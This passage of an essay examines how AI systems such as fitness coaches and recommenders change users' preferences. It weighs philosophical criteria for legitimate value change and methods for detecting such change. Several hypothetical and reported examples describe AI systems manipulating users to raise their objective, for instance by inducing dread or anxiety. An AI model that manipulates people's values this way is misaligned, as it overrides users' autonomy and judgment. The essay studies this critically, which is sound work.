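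Meta-preferences could also help distinguish Bob, whom the system turns into a conspiracy theorist, from Diana, whose trainer nudges her to exercise. Their ratings are identical, but Diana might wish, even when tired, that she were keener on exercise, whereas Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. We would have to ask them, and Bob's answer could depend on when we asked, because he may be delighted with his new beliefs once he holds them. Kanwal and Tran point out that when a person's layers of preference conflict, it is unclear which layer should have authority.

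### Weighing the selves against each other

Perhaps no single self should decide. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that we should make decisions on behalf of all our past, present and future selves, much as the head of an organization decides for members who disagree. He recalls in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he wrote the book after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child.

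His method gives each self a weight and takes the average of their scores. Pettigrew illustrates it with someone who has no children and values that life at 12 and parenthood at 8. As a parent, the same person would value parenthood at 128. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, the scores are:

parenthood: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38

remaining without children: 12

The average favors adoption, although the present self prefers not to adopt. Pettigrew would allow a nudge if the person's weighted scores favored it both before and after the change. The weights can differ before and after, because people often give the most weight to their current self.

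For the walker, the result of the test depends on how much weight is given in advance to the converted self. The original self gives ten weeks of pushing 10 points, and the converted self gives them 80. With three-quarters of the weight on the original self, the average is 27.5, below the 50 for being left alone, so the push fails the test. It would pass only if the converted self got more than 57% of the weight.

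If the walker gave each week's self equal weight, two selves would score the pushing at 10 and eight would score it at 80. The average is 66, which equals the coach's total under real-time reward because the coach does the same thing every week. Equal weights therefore bring back the incentive to convert people early, since an earlier conversion produces more selves who approve of it.

Pettigrew's theory is most open to criticism over how much weight to give each self. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to do so now, but knows that after he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should give more weight to his present self, partly because he is psychologically closer to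 that self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later want to give to charity. By the same argument, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably favor her more generous future self instead. Pettigrew's theory gives little guidance because it could accommodate either choice.

Another problem is measuring how strongly each self prefers one outcome to another, which we need to know to average their scores. Pettigrew uses a standard method based on gambles. If the best outcome scores 10 and the worst scores 0, and you would be equally happy with a certain holiday in Italy or a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, then Italy scores 7.5. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that the method fails when risk is part of what makes something valuable. Climbing a mountain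 would be a different experience without the danger, and the same may be true of many life-changing choices. A streak might be a minor example, if part of its appeal is that the walker could lose it.

Paul worries that we can't know what a new life will be like. Pettigrew answers that we can treat our future values as uncertain and estimate them from statistics and other people's testimony. A coaching company might do this better than the walker, because it would have ratings from thousands of converted users. But the company would also have to know how much weight the walker gives to future selves, and many people have never decided that. In that case, Pettigrew says, a nudger needs strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favor the nudge. Otherwise a powerful organization could decide what people's goals should be.

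### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule that doesn't need weights. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every self θ that the system could bring about.

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that self θ would expect to give policy π. Every possible self must consider the policy at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system chooses one that can't be improved for any self without becoming worse for another.

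This rule allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In the walker's case, the original self vetoes the push. The rule might allow reminding the walker to invite the neighbor if the original self rated such a week 6 and the converted self rated it 3, because both would prefer that week to being left alone.

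Every self that the system could create has a veto, including selves that nobody would want it to create. If the coach could turn the walker into someone who couldn't stand the neighbor, that possible self could block the reminders. A system with more power to change people therefore needs agreement from more selves. This is a sensible precaution, but it could also stop powerful systems from doing simple things that the actual user would welcome.

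Unanimous approval can also be misleading. Pettigrew describes someone who values parenthood at 128 and life without children at 120. As a parent, they would value parenthood at only 12 and life without children at 8. Both selves prefer parenthood, so a nudge toward it passes the veto test, even though the person would value their life far less after becoming a parent. Pettigrew's weighted average counts against the nudge because it is 99 for parenthood and 120 for life without children.

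One of Carroll and colleagues' examples has a similar structure. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. Because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, an AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The veto test allows this, even though the score he gives his situation falls from −1 to −5. They class the result as hard to assess.

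Whether these cases count against the veto depends on whether different selves' scores can be compared. If they can, the nudge toward parenthood makes the person much worse off. If not, the person may only have started scoring more harshly. Carroll and colleagues avoid such comparisons where possible, but Pettigrew's method requires them.

### Does every objective fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They worked out the best policy under each objective in their five examples and judged whether each result was acceptable, while acknowledging that readers might disagree. Six objectives led to at least one result they judged undesirable. They criticize the other two, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability, mainly for recommending inaction.

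The examples prove that the six objectives can fail, but not that they often do. A designer who knew that a coach's users were nothing like Derek might reasonably use initial reward. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows how every self would score every outcome, and they rightly say this strengthens their point. If no objective is satisfactory even with that knowledge, better estimates of people's preferences won't solve the problem.

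In the examples, wherever the two cautious objectives lead to doing nothing, Carroll and colleagues judge the result acceptable or close to it. The better argument against these objectives is that some products exist to change people. A tutor or a therapy chatbot that had to avoid all influence would be useless, and one that had to satisfy every possible self might be allowed to do very little. This argument seems right, though it is a judgment about real products that the small examples can't establish.

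In their most general argument, a system starts at random with either Bob or Diana. Any objective based only on the ratings and how they change must treat the two alike, because the mathematics is the same. If it is wrong to convert Bob and right to nudge Diana, every possible objective of this kind gets one of the cases wrong.

A designer can avoid this conclusion by using different objectives for different products, such as one for fitness coaches and another for news. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is easy in simple cases but doubt that it would work for social media, where one system may affect people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. The conclusion is therefore much stronger for a general-purpose assistant than for a walking coach. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which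 self should decide.

The other solution is to give the system more information than the ratings contain. One coach might win the walker over by explaining how brisk walking affects the heart, and another by sending alarming messages whenever a streak was about to end. If both coaches produced two weeks rated 1 and eight weeks rated 8, and the same preferences afterward, they would score the same on all eight objectives.

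## Judging a change by how it came about

One coach changed the walker's preferences by giving them something to think about, and the other by giving them something to dread. Most people would judge these changes differently, even though the walker ended up with the same preferences and gave the same ratings in both cases. To defend that judgment, we need a standard that covers how preferences change as well as what they become.

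### What the ratings leave out

Carroll and colleagues consider an objection to their argument about Bob, who comes to believe conspiracy theories, and Diana, whose trainer nudges her to exercise. The two cases may look alike only because the model is incomplete, and a complete model would include whatever makes Bob's case worse. They answer that developers would have to elicit all of this missing information from people, and that people in very different situations may well give the same ratings.

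A developer can learn a good deal about how a change came about without asking anyone. The coach's logs record which messages it sent and whether the user could turn them off. Carroll and colleagues also prove that a designer can turn any way of scoring a whole history into an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function, by storing the history as part of the state. So a system could, in principle, follow a standard that takes the process into account, though it is difficult to say what that standard should be.

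Even Diana's case depends on how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging her may be paternalistic, because she may have good reason to want to be left alone. It would help to know whether she had asked for a trainer.

### Three people who come to love jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate based on how it happened, regardless of what the person ends up valuing. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures. She illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz.

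Daniel once dozed off from boredom at a jazz concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and slowly comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system recommends video after video about it. A few weeks later, Finley is going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

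Daniel, Elsa and Finley all now love jazz, so the love of jazz can't be what is wrong in Elsa's case. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann looks at how far people determine the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She treats a change as illegitimate if the person lacks these abilities or something significantly impedes them. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then weakened her ability to leave. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never went looking for jazz, and the recommender served its owner's interest in revenue and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

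Ammann is harsher about recommender systems in general. When a company's power over its users changes what they value, she counts the change as illegitimate because the users took no meaningful part in it. This is hard to reconcile with her mixed verdict on Finley, who chose to go to the concerts. A commenter on her essay adds that even engineers at a wholly benevolent company would have to specify which changes are legitimate, and that their system could learn to exploit any mistake.

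Ammann's criterion does separate the two coaches. The walker could weigh one coach's explanation about the heart and ignore it, while the other coach's alarming messages worked by making it unpleasant to stop.

### Working toward a value one does not have yet

Daniel is doing what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiring. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), she defines this as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains it with her example of two students in a music class. Both want a good grade, but one would happily get it without learning to appreciate music, while the other would refuse any shortcut that taught her nothing about music. The second student can't yet say what is good about music, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

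Callard thinks the second student acts on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. Part of that reason, such as the grade or the chocolate, appeals to the student as she is, and part reflects the music lover she is trying to become. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, quotes Callard describing the student's position as an "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect grasp" of something good.

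A streak can have the same role as the chocolate. A walker is like the second student if they use a streak to get out of the door but would drop it if it spoiled the walks. They are like the first student if they would be just as pleased to earn the steps by shaking the tracker at home.

Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he set out to make himself enjoy the running too, and succeeded. He thinks ordinary reasons explain every stage. Running became easier, and he discovered new pleasures in it, such as controlling his fatigue. He objects to Callard's theory of reasons but agrees that people deliberately acquire new values, and that point of agreement is all we need for judging whether a change was a person's own.

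Thomason raises a more practical difficulty. Trying to like something is hard to tell apart from pretending to like it. Someone in a yoga class may not know whether they feel relaxed or are only telling themselves they do, and their friends may not know either. People also face social pressure to be a healthy person who wants kale and not donuts. A coach that praises every workout adds to that pressure, so its users may be especially unsure whether they really like exercising.

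People can also change without aspiring to. Thomason imagines getting up early to exercise because no other time is free, and discovering much later that she has become a morning person. She never set out to, but nothing seems wrong with the change. So although aspiration is good evidence that a change is someone's own, its absence is little evidence that the change isn't.

Callard also holds that people can aspire only to something good. In her view, a would-be gangster is merely ambitious. This restriction would make aspiration less useful as a test of how a change came about, because we would first have to decide whether a life organized around step counts is good.

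### Histories that undermine autonomy

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's autonomy depends on their history. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes a standard argument that it does. In this argument, two people have exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities, but one developed them in the ordinary way and the other had them implanted by brainwashers. If only one is autonomous, their histories must explain the difference, because their present minds are identical.

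The philosopher Harry Frankfurt took the opposite view. He wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" when we judge moral responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, replies with the case of an exceptionally kind woman who has worked hard to become so. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and she acts on them in the morning. Mele thinks she isn't responsible for what she does. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends a view closer to Frankfurt's, but accepts that such manipulation clearly wrongs its victim. That agreement matters more than the dispute when judging a coach, because the question is whether the coach has wronged its user, not whether the user deserves blame.

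In earlier work that Weimer discusses, Mele held that a value is not authentically a person's own if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacity to assess and revise their values, and as a result cannot shed it. This description fits Elsa well but fits few tracker users, since most of them chose the device and think about the information it provides.

Another of Mele's cases is closer to self-tracking. An addiction specialist decides, after careful thought, to make herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of the desire. She no longer has the desire autonomously, even though she acquired it that way. Mele proposed that people keep a desire autonomously only if they can get rid of it or do not rationally judge that they should. He left this condition out of his full theory, but Weimer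 argues that a theory of autonomy needs a condition like it.

John Christman offers a different test. In its current version, a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting at length on it in light of how they came to have it. Weimer objects that the process being judged has also produced the mind that judges it. A converted walker might read a complete log of the coach's messages and feel grateful for every one, so the test shares a weakness with approval in hindsight. But people may learn something new when they look at how a desire came about, and someone who learned that the coach had timed its warnings for moments of anxiety might well feel differently about their streak.

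### Influence that gets around a person's judgment

Definitions of manipulation are attempts to specify directly which processes are wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* groups the elements of these definitions under incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Daniel Susser and colleagues, for example, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks someone can manipulate without intending to, if they pursue some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

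*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* counts a program as having intent if we can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect its objective. The coach that pushed streaks because doing so gave it a higher ten-week total would meet this definition, but a step counter that applies a fixed rule would not, even if it changed the wearer just as much.

Covertness is the hardest element of manipulation to apply to trackers. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. A streak is visible and its purpose is obvious, but it can still work by making people dread a loss. The walker doesn't know why the coach chose Thursday afternoon for its prompt, but the reason may be harmless.

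*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on vulnerability. It describes manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgments, often but not always covertly, and contrasts it with persuasion by reasons people can consciously evaluate. This account suits trackers better, because a streak that relied on users' dread of breaking it could count as manipulative even if the manual explained how the streak worked.

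Intending to change someone isn't enough to count as manipulation under any of these definitions. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, discusses a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy way of life in order to change it. The warning can be honest, and the patient remains free to ignore it. A coach that displayed an accurate forecast to encourage its user would be in much the same position. Ortmann adds that some paternalistic choices are unavoidable, and that whoever makes one must be able to justify it.

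Some of the processes that worry these writers occur in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Among other things, they looked for users letting the chatbot make value judgments for them. In some conversations, Claude declared a third party "toxic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping the user work out what mattered to them. Sharma and colleagues object when people's judgments stop reflecting their own values, but they don't object to changed behavior or deference as such.

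Sharma and colleagues found that severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem they looked for was the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. The researchers mostly measured this potential within single conversations, so their results don't show how many people's values changed. The results do suggest that a developer who looked only at approval would miss the problem.

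### Limits on how far and how fast

Kanwal and Tran propose limits that a system must respect while it tries to improve someone's life. They call these limits meta-preferences and list five:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't cause too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person, looking back at the end, shouldn't strongly wish that things had gone differently.
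- Bounded influence: the system shouldn't move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: when the system's estimate of what the person wants is shaky, it should keep the person's options open.

Epistemic integrity gives a clear reason to prefer the coach that explained. If the other coach's warnings exaggerated the harm of missing a day, they made the walker's beliefs less accurate. Reflective endorsement is a hindsight test, so any change passes if the person is glad of it afterward.

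Judging a change by inner coherence can favor the wrong person. Tim Harford is in conflict because he follows his running watch while believing he should have gone with his friend, whereas someone with application capture, who judges every run by the watch, has no such conflict. A coach could therefore reduce Harford's conflict by completing the capture. It might also discourage aspiration, since the student who bribes herself with chocolate is in conflict until she comes to love the music.

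Bounded influence is the limit that gave the ten-week coach a budget, B. Written out, it restricts the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, and under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t) | π], E[θ(t) | π₀])

Here θ(t) is the person's preferences at step t, and d measures distance. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps may not exceed B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed δ.

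Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far the person is from the baseline at any moment. If δ is 0.5, a shift of 0.5 is equally acceptable whether it happens overnight or over a year. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap the difference between Δ(t) and Δ(t−1).

The budget B has a different problem, because it counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose a coach shifts someone's preferences by 0.5 in the first week and never changes them again. The total is 5 after ten weeks and 26 after a year. With a budget of 10, the coach would exceed the limit in week 21, although it had changed nothing since week 1. The formula therefore penalizes a lasting taste for walking, which most users hope for, more than a craze that fades. Designers could fix both problems, and Kanwal and Tran present their formulas only as a sketch.

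They also suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that systems with more power over people's preferences should face stronger demands for disclosure, reversibility, ways to contest what the system does, and measures of well-being that don't depend on engagement.

### Four people with trackers

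The criteria often agree about extreme cases such as Elsa's. Four hypothetical tracker users are more of a test.

A woman buys a tracker because she wants to become someone who walks every day. She turns on every reminder, knowing she can turn them off again, and after six months she looks forward to her walks. A man reluctantly starts running with a watch because his doctor advised it. He doesn't expect to enjoy it, but a year later he loves it. An employee joins a workplace step program for a discount on her health insurance. A year later, she considers any day below 8,000 steps a bad one, even on vacation. A man with a sore knee started a streak for motivation 400 days ago. He now thinks he should rest, but he can't bear to break the streak.

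| User | Can they steer and stop the change? (Ammann) | Did they aspire to it? (Callard) | Do they keep the value autonomously? (Mele's condition) | Did anyone manipulate them? | Is it within a limit on influence? (Kanwal and Tran) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who wants a push | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps not, since the change is large |
| Reluctant runner | He could stop, but did not steer | No | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
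| Employee in a step program | Only at a cost | No | Yes, unless she wants to stop caring and can't | Probably not, as the incentive is open | Depends on the baseline |
| Man with a streak | Not any more | Perhaps at first | No | Depends on whether manipulation must be covert | Perhaps, if little else has changed |

Only one criterion, the limit on influence, counts against the buyer, and it does so because the push worked, which is a poor reason to object. The runner's case again shows that requiring aspiration is too demanding, since he was merely lucky in what the doctor recommended.

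A change in preferences can begin well and still turn out badly, as it did for the man with the streak. He chose the streak freely, as the addiction specialist chose heroin, but both Ammann's criterion and Mele's condition count against what it has become. A limit on the size of the change could easily miss his problem, because he may want almost everything he wanted before, plus one thing he can't give up.

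The employee is the hardest case. Leaving the program would cost her money, which counts against it on Ammann's criterion. But she can weigh a discount like any other reason, so it doesn't bypass her judgment. Under Mele's condition, there is a problem only if she decides she should stop caring about steps and can't. If she has application capture, she will probably never decide that, because she judges her days by the step count. Weimer describes something similar in victims of mind control, who use their implanted values to assess the rest of their lives but seldom assess the values themselves.

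Of these criteria, the ability to stop seems the most useful for a coach. By this test, the change in the man with the streak looks bad, the employee's is questionable, and the buyer's and the runner's are acceptable. Designers can also act on it, for example by letting an injured user pause a streak without losing it. But people may not discover they have lost the ability to stop until they try. On day 200, for example, the man with the streak might have said sincerely that he could stop whenever he liked.

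### Degrees, childhood and baselines

Nobody fully determines their own values, so a criterion based on self-determination needs a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes the distinction between influences that undermine autonomy and those that don't as "extremely elusive", although philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine it. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees. That works well enough for comparing two designs of the same coach, since we can say which one leaves its users freer, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to allow either.

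Some people also want to give up the ability to stop. A runner might pay a large, nonrefundable marathon fee so that quitting in February would mean losing the money. Ammann acknowledges that her criterion would rule out some changes people might welcome, such as pressing a button to make everyone in the world peaceful, but she thinks doing without it would be more dangerous. For the marathon, it seems enough that the runner chose the constraint, understood it and will be free of it after the race.

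Childhood is a problem for any theory that requires people to have chosen their values. Parents and teachers shape children deliberately, and the children don't agree to it in advance. If a value is legitimate only when the person acquired it through earlier legitimate choices, nobody's first values qualify, and neither do any later values built on them.

Mele replies by requiring only the absence of a certain kind of history. He holds that people aren't responsible for an action if they had long-standing values that ruled it out, were themselves responsible for having those values, and acted because recent manipulation without their consent had suddenly and radically replaced those values. Young children have no long-standing values to replace, so an ordinary upbringing doesn't undermine responsibility in this way. This answers the objection, but the condition covers only sudden, radical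 changes. A coach usually works through small changes over months, so the condition would allow nearly everything a coach does.

A different objection to limits on influence is that somebody has to choose the baseline from which they measure change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* explains that a person's starting point is a bad choice because people change anyway, and a news service that never changed a reader's beliefs would be useless. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational program with a human tutor. The buyer's coach had a lot of influence compared with no coach, but might have had almost none compared with a good personal trainer.

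Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention fails when people's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction. The man with the streak is a mild example. A new coach that helped him stop caring about the streak would move him away from the course he was on, and could exceed the limit. Ammann's criterion handles this better because it doesn't depend on the size of the change. Helping him rest would restore an ability he had lost.

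### Preventing a change that would have been legitimate

A system can wrong people by changing them when it shouldn't, but Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is also wrong. We would call a society authoritarian if it kept people from pursuits that might lead them to new values. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable and so should protect their ability to change their minds.

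She uses Nguyen's idea of value collapse to explain how a metric can weaken that ability. People notice what they already care about, and an explicit measure narrows their attention further by defining what counts. No measure captures everything they care about, so they need to notice what it leaves out and adjust. With narrower attention, they notice less of what is missing, and the measure becomes harder to correct. This helps explain why people may not recover from value capture.

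If the coach draws the walker's attention to distance, the walker may stop noticing that the slow Thursday evening walks with the neighbor are the best of the week. They would then have no dissatisfaction to act on. The coach could also stop new interests from forming. Birdwatching, for example, involves a lot of standing still, so a coach that scores steps is unlikely to suggest it.

Ammann expects more capable AI to strengthen the effect. A person reading job applications may see an unusual candidate and realize the company should have been looking for something else. A program that ranks applications by fixed criteria will pass over that candidate more reliably than a person would. In her example of an assistant that benefits from predictable users, someone's taste in food narrows until they always ask for a burger and fries.

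Ammann argues only that measuring a value tends to narrow attention. Some people escape this narrowing, such as the survey participants who had changed their health goals.

A criterion based on how a change happened can't be applied when a system has prevented the change. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence handles this case better, because it compares the person with how they would have developed without the system. If the walker would have taken up birdwatching without the coach, staying the same counts as influence. But to apply the limit, somebody would have to estimate whether the walker would have done so.

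## How a change, its cause and its legitimacy could be detected

Researchers can gather evidence about what the coach did, even though nobody can observe how the walker would have lived without it. They need to find out whether a difference in the data is more than noise, whether the person now values different things, whether the system caused the change, and whether the change was legitimate. Each question needs different evidence. For example, a perfect experiment could prove that a coach made people care about streaks without showing whether it wronged them.

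### Is it more than noise?

Suppose the walker's daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,000 and one day's total doesn't affect the next. The averages for two single weeks would then have to differ by about 2,100 steps before chance became an unlikely explanation. If each average covered four weeks, a difference of about 1,050 would be enough. Answers to questions need a similar check, because people contradict themselves even when nothing important about them has changed.

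For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight features of each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The sessions were usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

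On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked whether the models from different sessions made the same predictions. They then split people at the median on both measures.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
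|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Changing | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights |

A split at the median labels about half the people "unstable" however steady everyone is. Someone who answered partly at random would also produce a different model in each session, because 60 choices are few for estimating the weights of eight features. A change in the model is therefore weak evidence that the person's preferences changed.

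The instability makes people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers. Predictions for the least stable people also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

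To separate change from noise, researchers could compare answers given close together with answers given far apart. Suppose the walker contradicts themselves on 10% of questions repeated within a day but on 30% of questions asked in January and again in June. Ordinary inconsistency would not explain the difference, unless the walker was remembering their answers from earlier the same day. Keswani and colleagues made remembering harder by shuffling the order of the patients and their features.

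Inconsistent answers also have different sources. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish constructed preferences from measurement artifacts. People construct a preference when they form a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. An artifact arises when the measurement fails, as when someone misreads the question. People may also answer without having a view, which researchers call a non-attitude.

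Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in a public dataset in which someone rated an identical chatbot exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. One of the artifacts was a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The same person also gave that reply a 1.

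These labels depend on how the researchers read each exchange. The scores alone would not distinguish a constructed preference from a real change of mind, but the difference affects what researchers do next. They should fix a question that is confusing, but if they suspect a preference was constructed, they can reword the question and see whether the answer changes. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. In 17% of cases, the same person's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

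Consistency checks can miss value capture. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent ratings, even if the researchers meant something else. Similarly, the walker could take "a good walk" to mean a pleasant one in January and a long one in June, yet answer consistently within each month.

### Has the person's valuation changed, or only their behavior?

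One way to detect a change in preference is a withdrawal test, in which researchers remove the number or the prompt and see what the person does and enjoys. Step counts alone don't show how much someone likes walking, so researchers also need enjoyment ratings from before the person started using the tracker and after they stopped.

| After withdrawal | Enjoyment as high as before tracking, or higher | Enjoyment lower than before tracking |
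|---|---|---|
| Steps stay up | Probably a new liking for walking, though perhaps only for long walks | Habit, duty, or a standard the person now applies without the device |
| Steps fall back | The display added steps without reducing the liking | Counting may have spoiled the walks, or the person misses the count |

These explanations are only likely, and they depend on timing. Someone who feels that uncounted steps are wasted might be miserable in the first week and fine by the sixth, so the test should last long enough for that feeling to fade. Withdrawal may also be incomplete, because many phones count steps, and a walker who knows that the route around the park is 4,000 steps can keep count without any device.

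*Deconstructing Fitbit to Specify the Effective Features in Promoting Physical Activity*, a pilot trial with inactive adults, shows how researchers could collect the missing data. Every evening, participants rated their motivation, including intrinsic motivation, but they all also read their step count from the device and recorded it. The trial therefore allows comparisons between features such as goals and social comparison, but not between counting steps and not counting them.

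Withdrawal tests don't show what people would give up for a higher number. To learn that, researchers could offer choices between steps and something the device doesn't measure. The method from the kidney study would suit this, although applying it to trackers is an untested proposal. The walker would choose repeatedly between two described evenings, A and B, and researchers would fit

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = a · (extra steps in A, in thousands) + b · (extra company in A).

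Company counts as 1 if the neighbor comes and 0 if not. If the January choices give a = 0.25 and b = 1, the neighbor's company is worth 4,000 steps. If the June choices give a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, it is worth 1,500. In this model, noisier choices shrink both weights in the same proportion, so the ratio b/a is less sensitive to careless answering than either weight.

Even a large change in the ratio wouldn't show whether the walker had new values or only new beliefs about health. The numbers themselves could also affect the choices, as in the experiments with hotels and interns that Harford describes. Researchers could check this by describing the distance in words to some people and in steps to others.

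Choices like these should reveal application capture, which a questionnaire about values would miss. Keswani and colleagues found a loosely similar pattern when they asked people, after the fifth session, how much each feature had influenced their choices. The reports differed most from the choices among people with stable answers, probably because these people relied on few features but still rated others as important. The evidence is thin, since the difference between groups was of borderline statistical significance and two other comparisons of stated and actual priorities found no reliable difference. These people also hadn't been captured by a metric, but the result illustrates how people can name considerations that hardly affect what they choose.

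### When the standard of judgment changes

After six weeks with a tracker, participants in *The Physical Activity Wearables in the Police Force (PAW-Force) study* reported about 28 more minutes of activity per week, but their average step count had not reliably changed. They may have taken up activities that involve few steps. They may also have begun to notice more of what they did, or to count more of it as activity.

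Health researchers call a change in the meaning of people's self-ratings a response shift. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, describe three forms, which would look something like this in the walker:

- Changed standards (recalibration): a walk that once earned 9 out of 10 now earns 7, because the walker has come to expect more.
- Changed priorities (reprioritization): distance counts for more in the overall rating, and company for less.
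- Changed concepts (reconceptualization): "a good walk" now means a long one.

Changed priorities and changed concepts are close to what Nguyen means by value capture, though the comparison is an inference. In medical research, a response shift often makes it harder to measure how well a treatment worked, but in the walker's case it may be the change that researchers are looking for.

Response shifts are hard to detect because self-ratings have no outside standard. Engineers can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* observes, people who rate their own lives have only their own standards. The usual workaround is the then-test. At follow-up, researchers ask people to rate how they are now and then to rate again how they were before treatment. The calculation is

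ordinary change = rating now − original rating

adjusted change = rating now − remembered rating

response shift = adjusted change − ordinary change.

Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used this test with 171 people having knee ligament reconstruction. On a 100-point symptom scale, where higher is better, the average score rose from 64 before surgery to about 82 two years later, a gain of 17 points. But looking back at that point, patients rated their knees before surgery at only 47. Measured from that rating, the gain was 34 points, twice as large.

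About three-quarters of the patients shifted by at least 10 points on at least one of six scales, but random error could account for many of these shifts. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 48% of people would differ by more than 10 points between two ratings on a single scale without any response shift. The average shift is better evidence, because random error wouldn't make patients remember their knees as worse, on average, than they had originally said. But an average can hide shifts in opposite directions. On the sports scale after one year, 32% of patients shifted substantially in one direction and 27% in the other, so the average moved by only 3 points.

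The then-test's main weakness is that it relies on memory. Sébille and colleagues list several other explanations for the gap. People who have put in great effort may want to believe they started from a low point, or may say what they think the researchers want to hear. They may also infer how they used to feel from how much they believe they have changed. A walker who had kept up a streak for a year might therefore remember January as worse than it was.

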